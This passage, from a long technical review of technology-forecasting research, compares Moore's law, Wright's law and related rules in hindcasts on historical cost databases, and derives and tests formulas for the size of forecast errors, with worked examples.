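| At least 5 data points below 35% of the ceiling | 61 | 155 |
| No unclear ceilings, erratic data or non-technologies | 34 | 121 |
| No near-copies of another record | 1 | 120 |

The second and third rules require a complete S-curve, with both the early rise and the levelling off, because nobody can score a forecast of where adoption will level off until it has done so. But these rules exclude technologies that are still growing as well as those that failed to grow. The fourth step removed lithium-ion batteries, carbon capture and high-speed rail because their records showed no sign of approaching a ceiling. Wagenvoort also deliberately kept solar and battery technologies out of the 120, partly because forecasting solar and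 wind was a main aim of the work.

Wagenvoort's database is much more varied than the Santa Fe database. Of its 120 technologies, 30 come from industry, 19 each from transport and agriculture, 17 from health and 15 from energy. Its oldest record is a count of European monasteries from 1113 to 1165, which shows that Wagenvoort defined "technology" loosely.

A technology that disappointed its backers can still qualify, because Wagenvoort estimated each technology's ceiling from its own record. Nuclear electricity is included even though it levelled off at a small share of the world's energy. Its record stops in 2002, while those for gas and hydropower run to 2023. The record for British steamships also stops early, in 1927, before their long decline. The collection therefore includes technologies that people later abandoned, but only their history before the decline, so it can't be used to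 test how well a forecaster would have anticipated that decline.

Wagenvoort also removed some of the shocks that real forecasters have to face and could not have excluded in advance. Wagenvoort cut the figures for American bauxite production from 1942 to 1944, when wartime demand for aluminium distorted it, and four years of South Korean gold reserves around the financial crisis of the 1990s. The Japanese cane sugar record now excludes every year before 1943, because the war had disrupted supplies. These cuts removed only 52 of about 6,000 data points, but Wagenvoort had already dropped whole records that jumped or fluctuated too much, including those for cobalt and nickel.

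Wagenvoort's check is stronger than Farmer and Lafond's on one point. Restoring the technologies excluded at the fourth step made little difference to the accuracy or calibration of the forecasts, so the judgements made at that step probably don't explain the results. But the check still left out the 184 technologies with short or incomplete records, which are the most likely to include early failures.

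### Capability records and newer collections

The engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues have instead measured capability across broad technical domains. Lafond and colleagues cite the Magee group's finding that costs fell exponentially even in domains where patenting, used as a measure of experience, did not grow exponentially. Capability measures can pick up improvements that a price per unit misses. But a domain can keep advancing while individual designs within it fail. A record of the best data storage available each year, for example, will rise smoothly as one type of device replaces another, and the designs that lost out will not appear in it.

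*Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (Tankwa, 2025) covers 292 territories, which widens the geographical range of adoption records but does not add cost data. Researchers at University College London released the *PANTHEON_D2.2_Techno-economic Database* (2025), which gives past production or capacity, cost and performance for more than 100 technologies that could help to eliminate greenhouse gas emissions. Its format is consistent across sectors.

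Farmer and Lafond wanted this kind of consistency but lacked the resources to create it. The database also includes technologies with too little history to support a cost trend. If its maintainers keep updating those entries whether or not the technologies succeed, a future hindcast could include failures that nobody had filtered out.

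## Which forecasting rules work on unseen data?

Simple rules have forecast best so far. In hindcasts on the Santa Fe records, Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs about equally well, and rules with an extra constant did worse. Production data helped only slightly, even though the researchers used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Patents may help with technologies that have no cost record, but the published tests mostly compare technologies with one another rather than forecasting later years.

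### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six rules that earlier researchers had proposed. In the table, p is unit cost, t is the year, q is one year's production and x is cumulative production including that year. The forecaster fits the constants a, b and c separately for each technology.

| Rule | Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | log p = a + b·t | Time |
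| Wright's law | log p = a + b·log x | All production to date |
| Lagged Wright's law | log p = a + b·log(x − q) | Production up to the previous year |
| Goddard's rule | log p = a + b·log q | The current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule | log p = a + b·log q + c·log(x − q) | Current and earlier production, separately |
| Nordhaus's rule | log p = a + b·t + c·log x | Time and production |

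Goddard's rule is based on economies of scale, where a big factory makes each unit cheaply however much the industry made in earlier years. Economists usually read Wright's law as learning by doing, where producers gain knowledge with every unit and never lose it. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule allows for both effects.

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts from successive past years, each time refitting every rule to all the earlier data. They defined the error as the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast cost.

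Their fitted lines did not have to pass through the latest observed cost. If a product was temporarily more expensive than its trend, the forecast for the following year began with a sudden drop, as it did in their projection for solar electricity. They could have started each forecast from the latest cost, but they wanted to test the rules as people had traditionally used them. They also found the errors were more stable when they did not start from the latest cost.

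A plain average of the errors would have been hard to interpret. Errors at 15 years are larger than errors at one year, only the longer records supply them, and forecasts made in neighbouring years tend to miss in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, which separates what is typical of a rule from what is peculiar to a technology:

√|error| = (A + A′) + (B + B′) · τ

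A is the rule's typical error at the start, and B is how fast that error grows with the horizon τ. A′ and B′ adjust A and B for each technology. The model treats these adjustments as random draws from one bell-shaped distribution, so it needs only three constants to describe them, instead of two for each of the 62 technologies. It also allows for neighbouring errors being similar. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's rule and used the model, with 16 constants in total, to summarise 37,745 errors from the remaining five rules.

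Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons because its starting error was significantly higher than that of any other rule. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule did worse at long horizons because its errors grew significantly faster than those of either version of Wright's law. The errors of Moore's law also grew faster than those of Wright's law, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

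These differences are small. A ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 across the five rules, and B from 0.024 to 0.028. Nagy and colleagues describe B as growth of roughly 2.5% per year, but this is growth in the square root of the logarithmic error, not in the cost error itself. Squaring that root and raising 10 to the resulting power gives the error as a factor in cost. With A at 0.175 and B at 0.025, a typical forecast is wrong by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years, and by a factor of almost three after twenty.

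Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. By the same formula, a 20-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 1.3 for a technology with the slowest error growth in their data, and about nine for one with the fastest. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest products to forecast.

The narrow win for Wright's law should also carry less weight because Nagy and colleagues scored its forecasts using the production level that actually occurred, as if someone in 1965 had known how much polyethylene the industry would make by 1970. Knowing future production can partly reveal the future price, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

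Bailey, Bui and colleagues (2012) had earlier favored production more firmly in *Forecasting technological innovation*, also using 62 technologies. They found that forecasts based on production were better than those based on time, including in randomly chosen subsets of the technologies. The two teams share authors, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Bailey and colleagues also suggest that revenue could explain part of the advantage. Revenue is price times quantity, so if an industry's revenue is growing, the price can't fall faster than output rises. Future production therefore limits how far the price can have dropped, even if nobody learned anything by producing.

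### Sahal's identity

Moore's law and Wright's law forecast about equally well because they coincide when cumulative production grows steadily. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Suppose that cost and cumulative production both change at steady rates:

p = p₀ · exp(μt) and x = x₀ · exp(rt)

The second equation gives the time it takes to reach any level of production, t = log(x/x₀)/r. Putting this into the first equation removes time altogether:

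log p = log p₀ + (μ/r) · log(x/x₀)

This is Wright's law with slope ω = μ/r. Solar modules fit it almost perfectly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the modules' price fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, which gives a slope of −0.381. When they estimated the slope directly from prices and production, they got −0.380. Nagy and colleagues also found a close match across 62 technologies, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

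A good fit to Wright's law is weak evidence that producing more of a technology makes it cheaper, because any quantity that grew at a steady rate over the same years would fit the cost data about as well.

Yearly production is often bumpy, but cumulative production is much smoother, since each year adds only a little to a large total. Lafond and colleagues worked out how much smoother. If yearly production grows at an average rate g with volatility σ_q, the volatility of growth in cumulative production is approximately

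σ_x ≈ σ_q · √tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to g/2 when g is small. With growth of 10% a year and volatility of 10%, the volatility of cumulative production is only about 2.2%. On a chart it would be hard to tell from a steady trend.

The same identity shows why Nordhaus's rule fitted the past so well but predicted so badly. If production has grown steadily, the regression can't separate the effect of time on cost from the effect of production. For a technology similar to solar, with cumulative production growing by 0.32 a year in logarithms and cost falling by 0.12, every pair of constants for which b + 0.32c = −0.12 fits the history equally well. The table shows three such pairs and the change in cost each predicts if production growth then slows to 0.10 a year.

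| Time constant b | Production constant c | Yearly cost change so far | Yearly cost change after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | 0 | 11% fall | 11% fall |
| 0 | −0.375 | 11% fall | 4% fall |
| 0.20 | −1 | 11% fall | 11% rise |

The first row is Moore's law and the second is Wright's law. The third is absurd, but with 15 noisy data points, a few chance fluctuations can be enough for the regression to choose something like it. The extra constant then describes noise, which is called overfitting. Nagy and colleagues suspect the same problem in Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule, which also has one more constant than Wright's law. The additional variable in either rule may well affect costs, but a short record of steady growth isn't enough to estimate by how much.

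### When production data help

Lafond and colleagues then compared the two laws on 51 products. They related the yearly change in cost to the yearly change in cumulative production, and started each forecast from the latest observed cost. They therefore treated price shocks as permanent, whereas Nagy and colleagues' fitted lines imply that cost will return to trend. As in Farmer and Lafond's tests of Moore's law, they used five yearly changes at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They took future production as known.

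Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law mostly missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better overall and at the longest horizons, but Lafond and colleagues put little weight on the long-horizon result because they had few forecasts that far ahead.

They also worked out when production data should help. If Wright's law is true, the expected squared error is

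σ² · [τ + (τ²/m) · r_f² / (r_p² + σ_x²)]

where σ is the volatility of cost that production leaves unexplained, m is the number of yearly changes in the estimation window, r_p and r_f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and the future, and σ_x is the volatility of past growth. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which no amount of production data can remove. The second comes from uncertainty about the slope of the experience curve. If production grew at a perfectly constant rate, the fraction would equal 1 and the formula would be the same as the one for Moore's law.

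For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, with cumulative production growing by 10% a year, the brackets come to 10 + 20 = 30 if growth is constant. With the 2.2% volatility from the earlier example, they come to about 29, and the typical error is less than 2% smaller than with constant growth. If the volatility were 10%, they would come to 20 and the error would be 18% smaller. Big swings in production help because they let the forecaster see whether cost responds to them, but most of the 51 products had no such swings.

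Even when production swings widely, production data helps predict cost only if cost follows those swings. Titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, had a very uneven production record, and accounting for production cut the unexplained volatility of its cost from 0.099 to 0.075. Production of hard disk drives was also uneven, but accounting for it raised the unexplained volatility of their cost from 0.314 to 0.364. These figures come from fits to the full records, not from forecasts, but they suggest that the value of production data depends a lot on the product.

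In about half of the cases, a standard check by Lafond and colleagues indicated that cost and cumulative production might be correlated only because both drift over time. Using yearly changes is a common remedy, but they acknowledge that it doesn't work well when production grows as smoothly as it does in their data. They showed that their forecast errors were about as large as they should be if Wright's law were true, but they did not try to show that the errors would be different if the link between production and cost were spurious.

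### Alberth's larger advantage for experience curves

An earlier test favoured production much more strongly. In *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, Alberth (2007) fitted experience curves to 12 technologies, including solar modules, memory chips, nuclear plants and the Ford Model T. According to Lafond and colleagues, the 2008 journal version found the experience curve "vastly superior" to a time trend.

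Alberth measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production rather than years. One doubling typically took between two and six years. Over one doubling, for which there were up to 130 forecasts, the average logarithmic error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By six doublings, only four technologies were left. In dollars, the forecasts were too low on average, because logarithmic errors that cancel can still leave an error in dollars. If a forecaster predicts $10 twice and the outcomes are $5 and $20, the logarithmic errors cancel, but the average outcome is $12.50.

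The choice of technologies could explain much of the disagreement with the later studies. Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and, with one exception, had data for at least three doublings of forecasts. Production of some of them grew quickly and irregularly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the growth of cumulative production had a volatility of 0.63 for laser diodes, an extreme case, compared with 0.13 for solar modules. Production data should help most when growth is fast and irregular. The tests on 51 and 62 technologies deserve more weight for products in general, but Alberth's result may be the better guide to a new product whose sales are growing in bursts.

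Alberth also assumed that production was known, but cites a review of solar forecasts made without that knowledge. In that review, some predictions from experience curves were about as poor as engineers' predictions. This was partly because the forecasters assumed that the latest growth in production, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue, and it didn't.

A fairly accurate cost forecast can still be a poor basis for a budget. Alberth's forecasts of the cost of electricity from combined-cycle gas turbines over two doublings, or eight to nine years, were between 18% too low and 10% too high. These errors are large relative to the total fall in cost, which was only 22% over the whole 16-year record. Alberth also used the same curves to estimate how much extra buyers would have to spend before the technology reached a target price, and these estimates were sometimes wrong by a factor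 of ten or more.

### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

Wright's law can guide a government's purchases only if more production causes lower costs. The past correlation can't prove this, since lower prices also lead to more production. Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer therefore studied the Second World War, when military orders grew because of the war and not because weapons had become cheaper.

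Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, take the wartime study as evidence that stimulating demand lowers prices. They add that Wright's law and a simple exponential trend had roughly the same predictive power in that study. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, who conducted the study, found that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

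If that split held for other products, an ordinary experience curve would overstate how much a subsidy can lower costs. Suppose the curve shows costs falling 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If half of that progress were due to time, an extra doubling would lower costs by only about 10%. It is far from certain that the split holds elsewhere, because wartime factories were switching to new products under unusual pressure, and solar manufacturers are not.

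Technologies can also improve significantly with little production experience, according to a 2015 paper by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee that Lafond and colleagues cite. Wright's law implies no progress when cumulative production doesn't grow. This is a serious objection to Wright's law as a complete account of progress, but a weaker one to using it to forecast products already on sale, which are the kind in the cost databases.

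Solar power over the next few decades should distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law better than the historical records have. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036. Growth in production therefore has to slow, and the two forecasts will then diverge. They put the median cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about $8 per megawatt-hour using Moore's law, and at $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible production scenarios. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast and call the choice of method an open question.

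Forecasting solar costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of how much solar power the world will install. Wagenvoort and colleagues offer a tested way to make one by extending S-curves, but their 90% range for solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16, or four doublings. If cumulative production varied by the same factor and costs fell 20% per doubling, the highest cost forecast would be about 2.4 times the lowest, before allowing for any uncertainty in the experience curve.

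Baumgärtner and Farmer could only partly test their method on their new data. They assembled about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs, covering 65 countries for solar and 68 for wind. They fitted their model to five-year windows and checked it against later years, but only for the difference between a country's costs and the world average. For solar, the predicted and actual differences in installation and other non-module costs had a correlation of 0.78 two years ahead, which weakened at longer horizons as countries moved toward the average. They did not test the worldwide trends, because two short series are too little data for an informative test. For those trends they rely on the earlier hindcasts, so the evidence for either law still comes largely from the Santa Fe records.

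### Component costs, research spending and patents

Splitting a cost into parts is a more promising use of extra data. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind turbines from the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, while the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data. As turbines become a smaller share of the total, the overall decline has to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a cost of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35, which a single trend line would miss. They got statistically equivalent results when they repeated the analysis without the latest data. For solar, both parts of the investment cost fell by about 12% a year, so the split made little difference.

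This approach still applies a simple rule to each part. A two-factor learning curve includes both production and research spending in one equation. Alberth describes several problems with it. Companies rarely publish what they spend on research, the benefits can take years to appear, and a study of wind and solar power found the effect of research "disappointing". A successful product also earns money that pays for more research, so research, sales and price move together, much as time and production do in Nordhaus's rule.

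Patents might avoid some of these problems because they are public and researchers use them to estimate a technology's rate of improvement without any record of its cost. But the number of patents is useless for estimating that rate. In MIT News, Christopher Benson explains that 3D printing had 300 to 500 patents and semiconductors about 150,000, yet both were improving at the same rate.

The characteristics of a technology's patents are more informative. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) combined a measure of how important the patents were with a measure of how quickly the latest knowledge was being used. The combined measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement, so it accounted for a little under 60% of the variation in that rate between technologies.

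Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, raised this to 64% for 30 technologies. They treated patents as a network linked by citations and measured how central a technology's inventions were in it. They also corrected for changes in patenting habits over time. They chose among possible measures using Monte Carlo cross-validation, which involves repeatedly splitting a sample at random, fitting a formula to one part and testing it on the rest.

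Random splits are a good guard against overfitting to particular technologies because they test whether a formula fitted to some technologies also works for others. They don't test whether someone in 2000, using only patents granted by then, could have predicted progress over the following decade. Where a cost record exists, patents would also have to predict progress better than the historical trend, which already reflects the technology's past rate of improvement, and a correlation with observed rates doesn't show whether they do.

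Most technologies have no such performance record, and for them there are fewer alternatives to patent data. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, divided the US patent system into 1,757 technological domains and estimated a yearly improvement rate for each. They had observed performance records for only 30. The other estimates assume that the relationship between patents and improvement rates found in those 30 holds in every domain, including those where no one has tracked progress. Researchers could compare each forecast in the Santa Fe hindcasts with an outcome, but they had no performance records against which to check most of these estimates.

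In 2015, Benson and Magee predicted how fast 11 emerging technologies would improve over the next ten years. They had first checked their patent-based rates against the historical rates of 28 technologies and found a close match. The ten years are now up, so anyone with performance data for the 11 emerging technologies can score the predictions.

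## How large are the forecast errors?

Technology cost forecasts can be wrong by a lot, but the typical size of the error is fairly predictable. Suppose a technology has been getting about 10% cheaper each year, with random ups and downs of about 10% around that trend. A forecaster with ten years of records should expect the cost ten years from now to be about 37% of today's, but anything from about a tenth of today's cost to somewhat more than it would be unsurprising. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this range and tested it on 53 technologies.

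### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Real costs never follow Moore's law exactly, so a forecaster has to decide what the departures from it mean. The traditional approach is to draw a fixed trend line and treat each year's departure as temporary:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift and e_t is that year's departure from the line. Each year's departure is independent of the previous year's.

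Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Each year, the cost changes by the drift plus a random shock n_t. The shocks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the technology's volatility. The shocks accumulate because the cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line.

Suppose a product costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper each year. In year 3 it should cost $73, but a shortage of materials pushes the price up to $95. With a fixed trend line, the forecast for year 4 is $66, as if the shortage had never happened. With a random walk, it is $85, and every later forecast is also 30% higher than it would have been without the shortage.

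Whether a cost shock fades or lasts depends on its cause. A shortage may end within a year, while a new safety rule can raise costs for good. Statistical tests for distinguishing the two cases are nearly useless on records of 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond compared the models' forecasts instead, and found that the random walk, which treats shocks as lasting, was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

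With a random walk, a forecaster can also work out the expected size of the errors before making any forecasts. Nagy and colleagues had to fit a curve to the errors to estimate how fast they grow.

### Deriving the error formula

The forecaster estimates the drift, μ̂, by averaging the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. The changes in between cancel, so this is just the total change over the window divided by m. The forecast for τ years ahead is then

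ŷ_{t+τ} = y_t + μ̂τ

The actual outcome is today's value plus the true drift over τ years plus all the shocks that arrive in that time. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

The second set of brackets contains the sum of the future shocks. The shocks are independent and each has a variance of K², so their sum has a variance of τK². Because positive and negative shocks partly cancel, the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as large after four years as after one.

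The other part comes from getting the drift wrong. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in every year of the forecast, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². Past shocks cause this mistake and future shocks cause the rest of the error, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is future shocks and the second is estimation error. A longer record can reduce only the second.

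The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data window. At longer horizons, estimation error is the larger term. With five yearly changes and a 20-year horizon, it makes up 80% of the variance.

### Putting milk and memory chips on one scale

A 15-year cost record allows only 45 hindcasts with a five-change window, and they overlap heavily. That is too few to test the formula on one technology, so Farmer and Lafond needed to combine the errors from all the technologies. But the raw errors aren't comparable, because some technologies' costs are much more volatile than others. Volatility was 0.02 for American milk and 0.38 for computer memory chips, so a logarithmic error of 0.2, or about 22%, after one year would be extremely unusual for milk but ordinary for memory chips.

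They therefore divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same five changes. The error of 0.2 becomes ten volatilities for milk and about half a volatility for memory chips. To combine errors from different horizons as well, they divided by the square root of τ + τ²/m, which is about 1.1 for a one-year forecast and 10 for a 20-year forecast when m is 5. So an error of ten volatilities after 20 years is about as surprising as an error of 1.1 volatilities after one year.

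These scaled errors would follow a normal distribution if the forecaster knew the true volatility, but an estimate from five changes is rough. A volatile technology sometimes has a few calm years, which make its estimated volatility much too low. Dividing the forecast error by this small number makes the scaled error very large.

Dividing a normally distributed quantity by a standard deviation estimated from a small sample, as here, gives a Student's t distribution. It resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails, so extreme values are more common. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The matching figure for the t distribution is 2.26 when the standard deviation is estimated from ten yearly changes, and 2.78 when it is estimated from five.

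Estimating the volatility also raises the average squared error, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3):

average of (error / estimated volatility)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

With five changes the factor is 2, and the formula gives 2.4 for one-year forecasts, 60 for ten-year forecasts and 200 for 20-year forecasts. Because the formula depends only on the horizon and the window, the same curve should fit every technology if each follows a random walk with its own drift and volatility.

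### The test on 53 technologies

With m = 5, the 53 records allow 8,212 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond used the 6,391 that were for 20 years ahead or less. Including the rest, which were for up to 73 years ahead, made little difference.

Ordinary significance tests don't work on overlapping forecasts, so Farmer and Lafond used simulations instead. For each technology, they generated an artificial record with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one, and made the same forecasts from it. They repeated this many times to see how much the average error would vary by chance if the random walk model were true. The artificial forecasts overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the comparison is fair.

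The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, a gap far too big to be chance. If all errors were this much larger and a forecaster used the simple formula with five changes, the 95% intervals would contain only about 88% of outcomes.

Farmer and Lafond simulated large shocks that were more common than a normal distribution allows, as a possible explanation for the errors. These shocks mainly increased errors at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at every horizon. The real errors also grew no faster with the horizon than they would in a random walk, although Farmer and Lafond had thought it likely that costs have long memory, which would make errors grow faster. Long memory means that the influence of past shocks fades extremely slowly.

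### Shocks that come in pairs

The explanation they settled on was autocorrelation, in which a change above the trend in one year makes another more likely the next year. They modelled it like this:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

Here v_t is the new shock and θ is the fraction of it that is added again a year later. If θ is 0.5, a shock that raises cost by 10% this year will add roughly another 5% next year.

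This makes long-range errors larger than yearly volatility suggests. If σ² is the variance of the new shocks, a single yearly change has a variance of (1 + θ²)σ² around the drift. But each shock eventually moves the cost by 1 + θ times its initial size, so over many years it contributes (1 + θ)²σ². The ratio of the two is

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

Lafond and colleagues give this as a simple correction to the squared error when both the window and the horizon are long.

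Yearly cost changes should show some autocorrelation even if the underlying shocks are independent, because many records give the average cost over each year. If a price jumps in the middle of a year, that year's average includes half of the jump and the next year's includes all of it, so one shock appears as two consecutive rises. For a pure random walk, this averaging produces a correlation of about 0.25 between neighbouring yearly changes, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27.

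Farmer and Lafond estimated θ in two ways and got very different answers. The first was to estimate it directly from each technology's full record. After they removed eight technologies with implausible values close to 1 or −1, 35 of the other 45 had a positive θ. The average, weighted by how many forecasts each technology supplied, was 0.25, about what yearly averaging alone would produce. The second was to find the value that made their simulated forecast errors as large as the real ones, which was 0.63.

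The table shows what these values imply, along with a later estimate by Lafond and colleagues.

| Source of the value | θ | Correlation between neighbouring changes | Increase in squared error | Increase in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| Lafond and colleagues, average of direct estimates | 0.19 | 0.18 | 37% | 17% |
| Farmer and Lafond, weighted average of direct estimates | 0.25 | 0.24 | 47% | 21% |
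| Farmer and Lafond, matched to forecast errors | 0.63 | 0.45 | 90% | 38% |
| Largest value considered | 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 41% |

With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the size of the errors well across the 20 horizons, though the real errors at one and two years were slightly larger than the simulated ones. The distribution of the scaled errors was also close to the t distribution. Chance alone produced a mismatch as large as the real one in 16% to 21% of simulations with θ at 0.63, depending on the measure used. With θ at 0.25, the figure was about 1% or less, and the fit was even worse with independent shocks.

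However, the test of the error sizes was only partly out of sample. Each cost forecast used only earlier data, but Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the simulated errors match the real ones, so the average size was almost certain to be right. That single value also worked at all 20 horizons, and the shape of the distribution fitted too, which is more impressive. Farmer and Lafond argue that one constant estimated from more than 6,000 forecasts should be fairly reliable, but those forecasts overlap, and almost half of them come from five long records. A stricter test would choose θ using half of the technologies and check it on the other half.

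There are also two reasons to doubt that 0.63 measures autocorrelation. First, direct estimates are most trustworthy for the six of the 53 technologies with records of 34 years or more, and these range from 0.04 for milk to 0.39 for primary aluminium, all well below 0.63. Second, as the table shows, autocorrelation in this model can at most double the squared error at long horizons. The real errors were close to that limit, so θ may reflect sources of error that the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time.

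Lafond and colleagues had this problem when they added the same kind of autocorrelation to Wright's law. Matching the forecast errors suggested a value of around 0.4, but the estimate changed with the length of the window and the longest horizon they included, when it should have stayed about the same if the model were right. They took this as a sign that the model was misspecified or that the process was changing over time, and used 0.19, the average of the direct estimates. The errors of Wright's law were still compatible with their simulations.

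The Oxford group has kept using models of this kind, and Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of the work. Baumgärtner and Farmer still used 0.19 in November 2026. They checked the resulting probabilities against the costs of Western and Chinese wind turbines, using five-year windows and 500 simulated datasets. Actual costs tended to fall in the lower part of the forecast range, but this tendency was not statistically significant. With only two short series, a moderate error in the probabilities would have been hard to detect.

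For realistic error bars on Moore's law forecasts, 0.63 is the more cautious choice because it reproduces the errors that forecasters would have made. It provides a safety margin even if autocorrelation isn't the cause of the extra error. Farmer and Lafond used it for their solar forecast, which widened the range.

Autocorrelation barely improves the central forecast. A forecaster who knows that half of this year's shock will recur can adjust for it once, but the shocks of later years soon outweigh that adjustment. When Farmer and Lafond made this adjustment, accuracy improved by only a few percent even one year ahead.

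### Progress slower than predicted

At long horizons, actual costs tended to be higher than forecast, meaning progress was slower than predicted. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, this bias was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond 11 years, the evidence for it is stronger, but fewer technologies have records that long.

The true bias could be larger, because Farmer and Lafond's filter may have removed technologies that started well and then stalled. But adjusting all forecasts toward slower progress would have worsened the model forecasts that Meng and colleagues tested, because those were mostly too pessimistic already.

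### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a drift of −0.10 and an estimated volatility of 0.10, and a forecaster uses ten yearly changes to forecast ten years ahead. That volatility is a little above the database median of about 0.07.

The median forecast is a change of −1 in the natural logarithm of cost. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the forecast cost is about 37% of today's.

Since τ + τ²/m is 10 + 10 = 20, the typical error is 0.10 × √20 = 0.45. Under the t distribution for ten changes, 95% of outcomes fall within 2.26 times this amount, or 1.01, of the forecast. The logarithm of cost should therefore change by between −2.01 and +0.01, so the final cost should be between 13% and 101% of today's.

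The next table builds up this range one source of uncertainty at a time. Each row includes everything in the rows above it, except that the last three rows use different values of θ. Those three are approximate because the formula for autocorrelated shocks is not exact with such a short window.

| What the forecaster allows for | 95% range, as a share of today's cost |
|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 20% to 68% |
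| An uncertain drift | 15% to 88% |
| An uncertain volatility | 13% to 101% |
| Autocorrelation, θ = 0.19 | 12% to 117% |
| Autocorrelation, θ = 0.25 | 11% to 122% |
| Autocorrelation, θ = 0.63 | 10% to 141% |

A forecaster who considered only future shocks would be confident that the cost will fall by at least 30%. When the other sources of error are included, the chance that the cost won't fall at all is about 3% with independent shocks and about 6% with θ at 0.63.

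The range is symmetrical in logarithms, so in money it extends further above the median of 37% than below it, and the average outcome is higher than the median. Even if the forecaster knew the volatility exactly and the shocks were independent, the average would be about 41%. The average is a better guide than the median when budgeting for many such technologies at once.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

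Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve erratically. When Farmer and Lafond plotted the volatility of each technology against its drift, a straight line accounted for 87% of the variation (R² = 0.87):

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

Technologies that improve faster have more negative drift and higher volatility. A drift of −0.02 implies a volatility of about 0.035, and a drift of −0.50 implies a volatility of about 0.40.

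The high R² depends heavily on five very fast technologies: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The other 48 have drifts between about −0.01 and −0.12. But Farmer and Lafond also fitted the relationship on logarithmic scales, where a few extreme values matter less, and the fit still accounted for 73% of the variation. In that fit, a technology that improves twice as fast is about 65% more volatile.

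The choice of technologies must have created some of this pattern. To pass the filter, a technology needed a trend that stood out clearly from its volatility. With a 15-year record, a technology with a drift of −0.02 could pass only if its volatility was below about 0.055, while one with a drift of −0.50 could pass with a volatility of up to about 1.4. The filter therefore removed slow but volatile technologies, such as American corn, with a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17. The filter can't explain why none of the fast technologies were steady, because a fast, steady technology would have passed easily. Even transistors, the steadiest of the five, had a volatility of 0.24.

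Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the link in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, as in finance, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

Whatever the cause, this makes cost forecasts much less precise for fast-moving fields. The table repeats the worked example for three technologies whose volatility lies on the straight line, again with ten yearly changes, a ten-year horizon and independent shocks.

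| Drift | Volatility | Median cost after ten years | 95% range | Typical error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.035 | 82% | 57% to 117% | 7.8 |
| −0.10 | 0.10 | 37% | 13% to 101% | 4.5 |
| −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.7% | 0.01% to 39% | 3.6 |

The top of the forecast range is about twice the bottom for the slowest-improving technology, and more than 3,000 times the bottom for the fastest-improving one. A forecast of the fastest-improving technology's cost in ten years is therefore little use for predicting what a buyer will pay. The buyer can be more confident that the cost will fall, since even the top of the range is a drop of more than 60%.

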